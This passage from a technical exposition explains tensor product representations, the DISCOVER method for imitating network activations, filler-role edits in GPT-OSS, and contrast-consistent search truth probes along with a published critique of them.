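| **Sum: "cats chase dogs"** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| dog ⊗ subject | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| cat ⊗ object | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Sum: "dogs chase cats"** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

The two sentences now have different codes. Recovering a word from its position is called unbinding, and it requires a vector that keeps one role and cancels the other. For the subject this vector is (1, −1), because

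(1, −1) · subject = 1 and (1, −1) · object = 0

For the object it is (0, 1), which gives 0 for subject and 1 for object. Taking the dot product of each row of a grid with these vectors recovers the words:

| Sentence | Unbind with (1, −1) | Unbind with (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| "cats chase dogs" | (1 − 0, 1 − 1) = (1, 0) = cat | (0, 1) = dog |
| "dogs chase cats" | (1 − 1, 1 − 0) = (0, 1) = dog | (1, 0) = cat |

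Unbinding with a vector u gives the sum of all the fillers, each multiplied by r · u, where r is that filler's role vector. The result is the wanted filler alone if r · u is 1 for its role and 0 for every other role. The role vectors themselves would not work as unbinding vectors here. Unbinding "cats chase dogs" with the subject vector (1, 0) gives (1, 1), a mixture of cat and dog, because the subject and object vectors are not orthogonal.

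Exact unbinding vectors exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. A two-dimensional role space can contain at most two linearly independent vectors. If the verb had the role vector (2, 1), the sum of the subject and object role vectors, then unbinding the subject would return the subject and the verb added together.

An alternative is to reserve separate units for each position. In the example, setting object = (0, 1) would make the first column hold only the subject and the second only the object. Smolensky describes two drawbacks in a shorter account from 1987, *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*: a network with reserved units has a rigid limit on the number of positions, and it cannot give similar positions similar codes. Overlapping role vectors avoid both problems but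 cause some interference, which grows gradually as the roles become too many to keep distinct. The method also extends to trees, such as the grammatical structure of a sentence, and splitting a tree into its branches is then a linear operation on its vector.

The work began as a reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument that neural networks cannot represent structure adequately, though Fodor and McLaughlin later denied that it answered the argument. Smolensky thought the learning methods of 1990 were too weak to produce representations of language, but added that if networks ever learned them, "we will still need to explain how the representation is done".

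### Imitating a frozen network

DISCOVER is a method for testing whether a network has learned such a code without being designed to have one. *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018) introduced it for recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time. McCoy and colleagues extend it to other types of network. Their running example is a recurrent network that reverses lists of one to six letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. One half of the network, the encoder, turns the list into a single activation of 64 numbers. The other half, the decoder, writes the reversed list from that activation.

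The method has four steps:

1. Train the network on its task, then freeze its weights and save its activations.
2. Choose a role scheme, which is a rule that assigns a role to every letter in a list.
3. Train an imitator that sees only the letters and their roles. It computes ĥ = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ) + b, and training adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b to bring ĥ as close as possible to the network's own activation h.
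4. On new lists, give the decoder ĥ instead of h, and count how often it writes the whole output correctly.

The matrix W accounts for codes that have the same structure but differ by a rotation or stretch. It also converts between codes of different sizes. In the list experiments, filler and role vectors of 20 numbers each gave a grid of 400 numbers, which W reduced to 64.

A probe could find word order in a small part of an activation and ignore the rest. The imitator has to supply everything the decoder needs, using a formula that allows letters to contribute only through their roles. The result therefore depends heavily on the role scheme. McCoy and colleagues tried five:

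| Scheme | Q | M | Z | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | first | second | third | fourth |
| Right-to-left | fourth from last | third from last | second from last | last |
| Two-directional | (0, 3) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (3, 0) |
| Neighbours | start_M | Q_Z | M_C | Z_end |
| Orderless | present | present | present | present |

All ten trained copies of the reversing network reversed every test list correctly. With two-directional positions, the imitation worked on at least 99.98% of test lists for every copy. It worked nearly as well with right-to-left positions and poorly with left-to-right positions, and it failed with the orderless code.

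The difference between left-to-right and right-to-left positions makes sense for this task, because a letter's position from the right is its position in the output. The experiment can detect the difference only because the lists vary in length. If every list had six letters, the two schemes would assign the same roles under different names. When lengths vary, the third letter from the left may be last in one list and fourth from last in another, but a left-to-right scheme has to give it the same vector both times.

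### Other tasks and other networks

McCoy and colleagues repeated the test on three tasks: copying a list, reversing it, and interleaving it by taking letters alternately from the start and the end (Q M Z V R becomes Q R M V Z). They used a simple feedforward network, a recurrent network, a standard transformer, and a transformer whose decoder sees only the activation at the first letter. They built the last one because a standard transformer keeps a separate activation for each letter, which makes binding almost trivial.

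Two-directional positions had an average accuracy above 0.99 in eleven of the twelve combinations of task and network. The exception was the restricted transformer on reversal, at 0.973. The orderless code did poorly in all twelve, as it must when a network has to reproduce order. Training networks to sort letters alphabetically was a more informative control, because the input order is then irrelevant. In that case, the orderless code imitated all four types of network at least reasonably well. Two-directional positions still did better for most types, so the activations retained some information about the order.

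The size of the role vocabulary doesn't explain which schemes win, although a larger one gives the imitator more numbers to adjust. The neighbour scheme has 729 roles but did worse in every combination than the two-directional scheme, which has 21. The left-to-right and right-to-left schemes have six roles each and often scored very differently. The neighbour scheme can't distinguish A A B A A A from A A A B A A, but such lists are rare. Its main problem is probably that it gives M between Q and Z the same vector whether M is the second letter or the fifth, while the network keeps those cases apart.

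### Testing for a lookup table

High accuracy on familiar pairs does not show that a network combines letters and positions systematically. To demonstrate this, McCoy and colleagues built two networks with known encodings. One encoder used a tensor product. The other gave every pair of letter and position its own random vector, so the vectors for "A in first place" and "A in second place" were unrelated. They froze both encoders and trained decoders to reproduce lists from their encodings. DISCOVER imitated both networks well, because an imitator with enough dimensions can act as a lookup table, with a separate vector for every pair.

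To separate the two cases, the researchers withheld some pairs of item and position. They trained new imitators on lists in which A never came first, B never came second, and so on up to F in sixth place, with similar exclusions counted from the right. They then tested the imitators on lists that contained these pairs. The imitation still worked for the network with the tensor product but failed completely for the one with random vectors.

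For trained networks, they compared the results with the best score a lookup table could get. Suppose the test list is A M C D Q W, and A, C and D are in positions where the imitator has never seen them. A lookup table could place M, Q and W correctly but would have to guess which of the six arrangements of the other three letters is right. With n unfamiliar pairs of letter and position, its chance of success is 1/n!. When the lists contained several unfamiliar pairs, the imitations scored well above this level on average for all twelve combinations except the standard transformer on interleaving.

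Some of these successes depended on an extra training term that pushed the imitator to leave dimensions unused. On validation lists with two unfamiliar pairs, the term raised accuracy from 0.54 to 0.97 for the restricted transformer on interleaving. The term contains no information about the withheld pairs, so it could not have produced these results if the network's own code were a lookup table. However, its effect shows that an imitator can fail on new pairs because of how it was trained, so such a failure is weak evidence against a systematic code.

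The formula also predicts how to edit an activation. To turn Q M Z into Q M U, one subtracts the imitator's vector for "Z in third place" and adds its vector for "U in third place". A reversing network should then output U M Q instead of Z M Q. Such edits had near-perfect accuracy in all three types of small network that pack the list into one activation. They change every number in the activation slightly, so their success doesn't depend on any single neuron representing a letter or a position.

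### Sentences in language models

Language models have no single vector for a sentence, so McCoy and colleagues studied the full stop, which comes after all the words and can carry information about them. For seven language models, they trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the preceding sentence from the activation at the full stop. On sentences like "The spy helped the poet", reconstruction was perfect from both the original activations and the imitations that used subject, verb and object as roles.

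Their more varied sentences included relative clauses and passives, in which a word's grammatical role no longer follows from its place in the sentence. For these sentences, two-directional positions gave a much better imitation than grammatical roles did. The full stop seems to record mainly the order of the words, though a reader who saw only the result for simple sentences could easily have concluded that it records grammatical roles.

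Experiments on lists of words also tested whether the size of the role vocabulary matters. A scheme that used the preceding word as the role had 301 roles and did substantially worse than one that used two-directional positions, which had 12. Both schemes contained enough information to reconstruct a list, because no word appeared twice in it.

The decoder in these experiments was new, so its success shows what information the full stop's representation contains, but not whether the language model uses it. McCoy and colleagues test what a model uses by replacing activations inside it while it does arithmetic, logic and coding tasks.

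### Four methods from one formula

Zhang and McCoy assume that activations have this form and derive from it four methods that researchers usually treat as separate: word analogies, linear probes, sparse autoencoders and activation patching. They first trained imitators to reproduce the activations of recurrent networks that copy or reverse six numbers. The networks' decoders gave the correct output from these imitations 99.97% of the time on average, and the imitations explained 94% of the variance in the activations.

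They then used sentences of the form "the linguist will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. For three embedding models, whose purpose is to turn a text into a single vector, the imitations explained 90% to 94% of the variance. The fit was weaker for the full stops of three language models:

| Language model | Variance explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.71 |
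| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.74 |

Zhang and McCoy suggest that the fit is weaker because nobody trained the full stop to serve as a sentence representation. It is unclear whether the missing quarter or third of the variance matters. One of their reversing networks worked perfectly with an imitation that explained only 83% of the variance, but variance that looks minor can still serve a function the network needs, as with the hard features in the experiments by Lampinen and colleagues.

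**Analogies.** Take four number sequences in which the second number changes from 1 to 5:

⟨2 1 7⟩ − ⟨3 1 0⟩ + ⟨3 5 0⟩ ≈ ⟨2 5 7⟩

Each activation is a sum with one term per position. Subtracting the second sequence's activation from the third's cancels the terms they share and leaves W((f₅ − f₁) ⊗ r₂), where r₂ is the role vector for second place. Adding this difference to the first sequence's activation swaps its 1 for a 5. With activations from the trained networks, the nearest candidate was the right sequence 99.2% of the time. Offsets computed from the imitator, without running the network on the second and third sequences, did at least as well for both number sequences and sentences.

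**Linear probes.** A probe for the subject can do its job in three linear steps: undo W to recover the grid, unbind the subject, and compare the result with the vector for each occupation. Since a series of linear steps is itself a single linear step, the imitator determines the probe's weights with no further training. These are the accuracies, in percent, for an embedding model and a language model:

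| Role | ModernBERT, trained | ModernBERT, derived | Qwen3-8B, trained | Qwen3-8B, derived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 99.3 | 89.6 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| Verb | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Object | 96.5 | 91.5 | 99.9 | 98.3 |

The derived probes also reproduced some of the trained probes' failures. In one network that reversed sequences perfectly, a trained probe identified the first number only 58.7% of the time and the derived probe 57.3%. The decoder could use information that neither linear probe could fully extract, so a mediocre probe score does not prove that a network has lost the information about a position.

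**Sparse autoencoders.** Zhang and McCoy also built a detector for each pair of occupation and role, such as "actor as subject", and used the detectors as the dictionary of an autoencoder. The derived autoencoders reconstructed activations with an average R² of 0.96. In 94.9% to 99.98% of comparisons, a derived component was stronger on a sentence that contained its pair than on one that did not. These rates were close to those of autoencoders trained with the right labels and mostly above those of autoencoders trained without labels.

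The autoencoder's R² of 0.96 is consistent with the imitator's lower score of 0.64 to 0.74 on language models, because the two scores measure different things. An autoencoder is given the activation it has to rebuild and can adjust the strength of each component to match. The imitator is given only the words and has to treat each pair as fully present or absent. Its task is harder, so its score is the better guide to how completely the formula describes these language models.

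**Activation patching.** Given "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", a model should continue with "actor". Copying in an activation from the same prompt with "linguist" in place of "actor" can change the answer to "linguist". According to the formula, the two activations differ by W((f_linguist − f_actor) ⊗ r_subject), so one can calculate the replacement instead of recording it. Zhang and McCoy did this at every layer and token of three language models. The effects of calculated and recorded patches correlated above 0.999, and for both, the location where patching changes the answer moved from the subject to the last token in later layers.

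Some of these derivations don't depend on multiplication. Even if "linguist as subject" and "linguist as object" had unrelated vectors, the terms in the analogy would cancel and replacing one subject with another would be a fixed shift, because both results require only that an activation be a sum of pair vectors. Zhang and McCoy's imitators also had enough dimensions to learn a separate vector for every pair, the loophole McCoy and colleagues exposed with their random encoder.

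The stronger evidence for multiplication comes from an additional experiment with withheld pairs. On number sequences, the decoders gave the right output 94% of the time on average, with a range of 82% to 100%. For the embedding models, average R² was 0.95 on sentences with withheld pairs and 0.97 on the others. Zhang and McCoy did not run this test on the three language models, but McCoy and colleagues ran a similar one on the full stops of seven language models. The imitations again did substantially better than a lookup table could, except in some first layers.

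### Shared parts beneath separate directions

A set of linear probes can also hide structure. The Othello network described earlier has a linear direction for each possible state of each square ("mine", "yours" or "empty"), which makes 64 × 3 = 192 directions. An ordinary probe does not relate the direction for "D3 is mine" to the one for "D4 is mine".

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a probe that has to build all 192 from shared parts. It learns one vector r for each square, one vector f for each state, and a linear map from the activation to a grid B. The score for a square and a state is

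score = rᵀ B f

With 52 numbers per square and two per state, the probe classified squares with 99% accuracy, as did the separate linear probes. Multiplying its parts back together gave directions close to those the linear probes had learned independently. The first principal component of the three state vectors separated empty squares from occupied ones, and the second separated "mine" from "yours".

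The probe used 56,582 numbers, compared with 98,304 for the separate probes. To check whether the separate probes were redundant, Lee and colleagues compressed them with a standard method that keeps the largest patterns in their weights. When compressed to about the size of the new probe, they reached only 85%.

This comparison overstates the saving. Raising all three scores for a square by the same amount does not change the prediction, so a probe needs only two directions per square, or 65,536 numbers in total. The new probe is about 14% smaller than that. It was also trained at its smaller size, whereas the compressed probes had part of their weights removed after training and were not retrained.

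The arrangement of the square vectors is better evidence. About 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among these vectors were also its neighbours on the board. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explained 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were. When the researchers replaced the network's activations with sums of random vectors, one for each square and state, and kept the same distribution of boards, distance explained 24% of the variation. For a probe trained on boards with random colours, it explained 3%. Some of the geometry therefore comes from which boards occur in Othello, but a good part comes from the network.

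The researchers also changed a square's state in the grid, translated the change back into the activation, and checked which moves the network then considered legal. There were almost no errors, even after several simultaneous edits. Edits with the separate linear directions worked equally well, so the experiment confirms that the network uses the board information but isn't evidence for one description over the other. Lee and colleagues accordingly claim only that the linear directions can be factored into shared parts, not that the network itself stores squares and states separately.

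### Roles, rival codes and missing mechanisms

An experimenter has to specify the roles for both the imitators and the Othello probe. That is easy for a board or a short list but much harder for ordinary text, where nobody has catalogued all the relevant positions. McCoy and colleagues chose simple domains so that they could study how networks encode structure without also having to work out which structure was there. An earlier version of DISCOVER by Soulos and colleagues learned its own role scheme, but the 2026 experiments don't use it.

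A successful scheme may also make more distinctions than the network's own. Two-directional positions include left-to-right positions, so an imitator that uses them can reproduce a network that counts only from the left. To find out which distinctions the network needs, one would have to simplify the scheme until the imitation failed, and McCoy and colleagues did not do this.

DISCOVER also cannot single out the tensor product among similar codes. Researchers have proposed many ways to bind vectors, such as holographic reduced representations, and McCoy and colleagues note that all the major ones are special cases of a tensor product followed by a linear map. Their results therefore support the family of codes that multiply fillers with roles and add up the products, but don't show which of these codes a network uses.

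The imitator's formula describes the finished activation but not how the network computes it, and most networks have no built-in operation that computes a tensor product. McCoy and colleagues compare the formula to a description of a bird's feather that doesn't explain how feathers grow. They leave open how the layers build the code, how later layers read it, and how it develops during training.

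## Arithmetic, syllogisms and code inside one language model

A language model has to keep track of much more than a network that only copies, reverses or interleaves letters, so its activations may be less tidy. McCoy and colleagues therefore also tested language models, first at the full stop and then throughout the input of GPT-OSS-20b, a model with roughly 20 billion parameters whose weights OpenAI published in 2025.

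### The full stop as a summary

The researchers trained their full-stop decoders on activations from five layers of each of the seven models. Each activation has between 1,600 and 5,376 numbers, depending on the model. An output counted as correct only if every word matched. The decoders typically reproduced over 85% of word lists and over half of varied sentences such as "The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer".

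Word-order roles could have done better than grammatical ones on these sentences only because the decoders had to output the words in order. McCoy and colleagues therefore trained new decoders to output each sentence's grammatical tree instead. Word-order roles still did better, perhaps because the decoder can work out the grammar from the sequence of words.

In GPT-OSS's middle layer, the decoder reconstructed 71% of the varied sentences from the model's own activations but 96% from the imitator's approximations of them, even though it was trained only on real activations.

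McCoy and colleagues think that the real activations follow the filler-role formula imperfectly, that the decoder learned to rely on the formula, and that the imitator supplies a clean version of it. They count this as evidence for limitivism, the view that networks only approximate symbols. The explanation is plausible, because a decoder that relied on something else should have failed on the clean version. But the imitator has an unfair advantage, since it receives the words as input and can't lose any of them. Suppose the code for "cat" is (1, 0), the code for "dog" is (0, 1), and a real activation has blurred "cat" into (0.4, 0.5). The decoder outputs "dog". The imitator receives "cat" as input, so it supplies (1, 0). The 96% is therefore evidence that the decoder can read codes of this form. The 71% is the better guide to how much of the sentence it can recover from the real activation.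 The comparison also doesn't show that the rest of the real activation is noise. It may hold information that the language model needs to predict the next word but the decoder doesn't use.

Decoding information from a language model's activations at full stops also doesn't show that the model uses those activations. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) tested this by fine-tuning three models to answer puzzles such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" with "true", "false" or "unknown". At one layer at a time, they set the activations at the full stops and question mark to zero to test whether they were necessary. They also set all the other activations to zero to test whether the punctuation was sufficient. The punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers, one of a DeepSeek model's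 24 layers and none of Gemma's.

Even GPT-2's result is weaker evidence for sentence summaries than it looks, because in its last five layers the question mark alone was enough. The question mark ends the prompt, so it may already carry the answer by then. Chauhan and colleagues also copied the first full stop's activation from a source prompt into another prompt, then asked about the source prompt's content. DeepSeek gave the answer that fitted the source prompt about 60% of the time when the activation was copied at layer 4, but only about 20% at other layers. In Gemma the copying had a negligible effect. Some models apparently pass information through a full stop briefly, and others hardly do so.

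### Replacing the whole input

To find out what GPT-OSS uses, McCoy and colleagues dropped the separate decoder and let the model answer for itself. They chose six tasks in which the answer depends on structure:

| Task | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 7 + −6 × 3 | −11 |
| Syllogisms | No polite agents are painters. All gamblers are painters. | No gamblers are polite agents. |
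| Code execution | One function puts "Q" in front of a list and another reverses it. Apply the first to y, where x = U, C and y = S, M, V. | Q, S, M, V |
| Passive | The spy helped the poet. | The poet was helped by the spy. |
| Present tense | The economists stopped the polite tourists. | The economists stop the polite tourists. |
| Questions | The professor who the painter will encourage would visit the musician. | Would the professor who the painter will encourage visit the musician? |

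In the syllogism task, the prompt lists four possible conclusions and asks for the first one that follows. Each prompt contains at least one worked example and ends with the marker that opens the model's final answer, so GPT-OSS has to answer without first writing out its reasoning. It got 76% of the syllogisms right, 94% of the passives and over 96% on each of the other tasks.

The researchers left the activations for the instructions and worked examples unchanged, since these are the same for every question. They trained one imitator for each of the model's 25 layers, covering every token from the start of the question to the end of the prompt. Then they replaced all of these activations at once, in every layer, and had GPT-OSS write its answer. The model uses the activations of earlier tokens as it writes, and those for the question now came only from the formula.

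A language model's activation for one word can also carry traces of the words before it, so a role scheme has to specify which words each activation contains as well as how it marks their places. The five schemes make these assumptions about the activation at "helped" in "The spy helped the poet":

| Scheme | Contents of the activation at "helped" |
|---|---|
| Orderless | "the", "spy" and "helped", with no positions |
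| Own position | "helped", with its two-directional position |
| All positions | "the", "spy" and "helped", each with its two-directional position so far |
| Own task role | "helped" as the verb |
| All task roles | "the" as the subject's article, "spy" as the subject noun and "helped" as the verb, each as seen from the verb |

In "The tall poet helped the spy", "as seen from the verb" means that "spy" has one role vector in the activation at "helped" and another in the activation at "poet". "Tall" probably affects the activation at "poet", which it describes, differently from the activation at "spy", and a single role for "tall" couldn't express this difference. In the code task, a role might be "second letter of list y". In arithmetic, a number's role includes whether it is negative and which operators have come before it.

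The scheme with all task roles did best on all six tasks. Its average accuracy fell furthest below GPT-OSS's own in arithmetic, by 2.36 percentage points. It had more roles than the next-best scheme, the one with all positions, in every task except syllogisms, where it did better with fewer roles (1,772 against 1,956). The two schemes scored similarly on the three language tasks, so we can't conclude from these scores alone that GPT-OSS tracks grammar rather than word order.

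The scores also don't show that the imitation makes the same mistakes as the model, because McCoy and colleagues marked each answer as right or wrong. On syllogisms, where GPT-OSS fails about a quarter of the time, an imitation could reach a similar score while failing on different questions.

### Editing a filler and editing a role

If an activation is a sum of filler-role pairs, changing one pair should change the model's answer in a predictable way. For example, to change the 3 to an 8 in −2 + 3 × −4, which equals −14, the researchers subtracted the imitator's vector for 3 in its role from GPT-OSS's own activations and added the vector for 8 in the same role. They had to repeat this at every later token that should contain information about the 3, using that token's role vector. GPT-OSS should then answer −34, and edits of this type succeeded 97.8% of the time.

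Editing a role moves a word without replacing it. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the researchers subtracted "polite" as an adjective of the object and added it as an adjective of the subject. When asked for the present tense, GPT-OSS should then write "The polite economists stop the tourists", and it made the expected change in 98% of edits that moved adjectives. Moving a longer phrase requires many such changes at once, and moving a relative clause can also force a verb inside it to change from singular to plural.

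These are some of the edits, with their success rates:

| Task | Edit | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Replace a number | 97.8% |
| Arithmetic | Swap two numbers | 97.8% |
| Code | Replace a letter in a list | 99% |
| Code | Change how often a function repeats its list | 100% |
| Code | Call the other function | 95% |
| Code | Apply the function to the other list | 96% |
| Code | Move a letter from one list to the other | 95% |
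| Present tense | Move an adjective | 98.0% |
| Present tense | Move a prepositional phrase | 89.2% |
| Present tense | Move a relative clause | 95.8% |

The six tasks involved 31 types of edit, with 100 edits of each type, and the edits succeeded 90.3% of the time on average. The types in the table average about 96%, so the rest must have succeeded less often on average.

The role edits are more informative. Replacing one noun with another, as Zhang and McCoy did, would work even with a lookup table, but moving a word tests whether the model reads the word's place from the activations. GPT-OSS handles position by rotating the vectors that its attention mechanism compares, so it has no built-in position vectors that an edit could accidentally alter. The model must therefore have learned to represent the places that these edits changed.

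McCoy and colleagues then repeated the edits on the target words alone, without changing their traces in other tokens. Replacing a filler still worked almost as well, but moving a word to a new role was much less effective. GPT-OSS seems to get a word's identity mainly from the word itself, while information about its role is spread over many tokens. Researchers who intervene on one token at a time could therefore miss the structure even if they find the words.

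A role edit might still work by changing a word's place in the string rather than its place in the grammar. To separate these, the researchers used pairs of sentences such as:

- The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian.
- The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian.

In both sentences, making "popular" describe the librarian moves the word from fifth to eighth place. But in one sentence it moves from a phrase about the subject to the object, and in the other from the object to a phrase about the object. The researchers calculated an edit for each sentence and applied each edit to both sentences. If only word order mattered, the two edits would be interchangeable.

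Edits succeeded 94% to 100% of the time when applied to the sentence they were made for. When applied to the other sentence, they succeeded at most 7% of the time with prepositional phrases like "behind the librarian", which is good evidence that GPT-OSS represents grammatical place. The evidence was weaker for relative clauses such as "who the professor stops", where mismatched edits succeeded up to 61% of the time. GPT-OSS may partly use word order there, or the two grammatical changes may have similar vectors.

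### Pairs the imitator had never seen

A lookup table with an unrelated vector for each pair of word and role could also produce good imitations and successful edits. To test for this, McCoy and colleagues withheld some pairs while training the imitator, as they had done with letter lists. In arithmetic, for example, 1, 2 and 3 never came first during training, 4, 5 and 6 never came second, and 7, 8 and 9 never came third.

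The imitator then has to build its vector for "1 as the first number" from what it has learned about 1 in other places and about other digits in first place. This works only if GPT-OSS combines digits and places in a regular way. As with the letter lists, the baseline is a lookup table that gets every familiar pair right and arranges the rest at random, so the table's chance of success with n unfamiliar pairs is 1/n!.

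For the full stops, the result depended on the extra training term that pushes the imitator to leave dimensions unused. This term contains no information about the withheld pairs. In trial runs on three models with five unfamiliar pairs, the imitation worked 86% to 90% of the time with the term and never without it, compared with a baseline of 1/120 (under 1%).

The GPT-OSS scores come from the trial runs used to set the term's strength. Each question contained two unfamiliar pairs, so the baseline is 50%.

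| Task | Without the term | Best setting |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 8% | 43% |
| Syllogisms | 79% | 94% |
| Code execution | 93% | 100% |
| Passive | 100% | 100% |
| Present tense | 100% | 100% |
| Questions | 100% | 100% |

The final tests used other withheld pairs and had the same outcome. When there were more unfamiliar pairs, every task except arithmetic was well above the baseline.

The baseline is too low for arithmetic, because a lookup table that confuses the 6 and the 9 in 2 + 6 × 9 still gives 56. The failure is therefore slightly worse than the table of results suggests. But there are only ten digits, and the training data for each place lacked three of them, so the imitator had little data for learning what a place contributes. McCoy and colleagues also point out that noise can cause a failure. The result therefore doesn't show that GPT-OSS uses a lookup table for arithmetic,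 but nothing else in the experiments rules one out. The small gap of 2.36 points and the 97.8% success rate for replacing a number both come from imitators that had seen every pair of digit and place, so a lookup table could explain both.

The other five tasks passed in a restricted form. A noun withheld from the subject role might still appear at the same point in the string in another role, which would give the imitator a hint. To prevent this, the researchers used a fixed frame for each task. In the passive task, for example, every subject and object came with a phrase like "behind the painter who advised the reporter". The test shows that GPT-OSS combines nouns with places systematically within such a frame, but not that the codes for "librarian" and "subject" combine in the same way in sentences with other structures.

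### Where the inference happens

Of the four tests, these experiments best satisfy the test of use, because GPT-OSS itself answers from the replaced and edited activations. A separate decoding test is less important here, since the model could not answer correctly from activations that lacked the necessary information. The codes also extend to new combinations, except in arithmetic. The experiments barely test whether the codes obey logical laws. For the syllogism about gamblers, the formula records that "no" opens one premise, "all" opens the other, and "painters" ends both. It has no term for whether a conclusion follows, and it could describe an invalid argument in the same way.

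In the imitator's formula for arithmetic, each digit contributes a vector that depends on its place and the operators before it, but not on the other digits. No weighted sum of such an activation's entries can equal the product of two digits, just as no weighted sum of a and b equals XOR. Yet GPT-OSS still gets nearly all of the arithmetic right when these activations replace its own, so it must be able to multiply after the replaced tokens, while it writes its answer. It may also multiply earlier when its activations aren't replaced, but this experiment can't show whether it does.

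The imitation also leaves out work that GPT-OSS has to do while reading. The researchers wrote a separate program for each type of task to assign the roles. For 7 + −6 × 3, the program labels the 6 as the second number, as negative and as following a plus sign. GPT-OSS has to derive something similar from the tokens alone, and the formula doesn't explain how. GPT-OSS may also use fewer distinctions than the program. The researchers assumed the same roles in all 25 layers, although different layers probably encode different parts of them.

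The tasks are also narrow. The arithmetic task uses only two patterns, a × b + c and a + b × c, with whole numbers from −9 to 9. That makes 13,718 possible expressions (2 × 19³), and the imitator trained on more than three quarters of them. The other tasks have far more possible inputs, but their templates are equally strict.

McCoy and colleagues also ran the six tasks on only one model, GPT-OSS, and the analysis took over 3,000 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors. The Othello probe of Lee and colleagues is independent evidence for filler-role structure, but it comes from a network trained on a board game. GPT-2, DeepSeek and Gemma differed greatly in their use of punctuation, so other language models may also spread structure over their tokens differently from GPT-OSS.

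## Truth and negation

The filler-role code in GPT-OSS records which word fills which role, but "Paris is in Spain" and "Paris is in France" have the same roles. Whether a network also represents which sentence is true is a separate question. One attempt to answer it used a statistical method with a law of logic built in.

### A probe trained on a law of logic

A truth probe normally needs labelled examples, which limits its training to statements whose truth the researcher knows. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed using the law of negation instead of labels, by searching for a direction along which a statement and its negation always come out opposite. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), has five steps:

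1. Turn each yes-or-no question into two statements, x⁺ and x⁻. "Are cats mammals?" becomes "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both through the network and save the activation at the last token.
3. Subtract the mean of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". Without this step, the easiest difference to find within a pair would be the final word.
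4. Train a linear probe p to minimise the loss below.
5. Answer "yes" if the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) is above 0.5.

The loss for one pair is

loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term penalises violations of the law of negation. A constant output of 0.5 satisfies that law, so the second term penalises the smaller of the two probabilities. Neither term uses the correct answers. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two outputs of 0.5 give 0.25.

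The law is symmetric between truth and falsehood, so a consistent probe that gets every answer wrong has the same loss as one that gets every answer right. Burns and colleagues measured each probe's accuracy with its answers as given and with them reversed, then kept the higher figure, so no probe could score below 50%.

They tested six models on ten datasets of questions about areas such as sentiment, topic and common sense. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, excluding one model that had been trained on most of the datasets. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels gave 83.7%. When wrongly answered questions were placed before the prompt, the accuracy of UnifiedQA's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS didn't fall. CCS therefore looked like a way to find out what a model has learned even when its answers are wrong.

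A result from Burns and colleagues had already suggested that the law contributed little. They also took the difference between the two activations in each pair and used the first principal component of these differences as the classifier. This method averaged 70.1% accuracy, although PCA has no term for consistency.

### Any yes-or-no feature satisfies the law

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss doesn't single out truth. Take any yes-or-no feature of the questions, such as a random word that someone has added to each prompt. Let the probe output 1 for x⁺ and 0 for x⁻ if the word is "banana", and the reverse if it is "shed":

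| Question | Correct answer | Random word | p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | yes | banana | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | no | banana | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Is Rome in Italy? | yes | shed | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Is iron a gas? | no | shed | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The probabilities in each row sum to one and the smaller of the two is zero, so the loss is as low as possible. But the probe answers "yes" whenever it sees "banana", and gets two of the four questions right. A second theorem shows that any CCS probe can be converted into a probe for any other feature without changing a corrected, symmetrical version of the loss.

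The proof works because truth here, like the competing features, depends on whether the stated answer matches some other answer. "Are cats mammals? Yes" is true because the stated answer matches the correct one. "The stated answer matches Alice's opinion" and "the stated answer matches the random word, with 'banana' counting as yes" also switch value when the stated answer changes from "yes" to "no".

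The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that any of them is linear or that training finds them. If an activation were only the sum of a vector for the stated answer and a vector for the random word, step 3 would remove the first and leave the same vector in both halves of the pair. The probe would then give both halves the same probability and break the law. The probe needs the XOR of the stated answer and the random word, and language models seem to contain many XORs of unrelated features.

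Farquhar and colleagues tested this with film reviews and Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, adding "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS, PCA and a clustering method all predicted the sentiment of the reviews well with ordinary prompts, but accuracy on sentiment fell to 50% when the words were added. PCA and clustering predicted the random word instead. CCS's results depended on the probe's random starting weights, and many probes predicted the word with 100% accuracy.

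The researchers also tried a more realistic distraction than ending half the prompts with "Banana". They described a character, Alice, as an expert whom everyone copies, and inserted "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. All three methods then predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. In another experiment, they wrote in the prompt that Alice always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers about companies, while PCA and clustering mostly gave the right ones.

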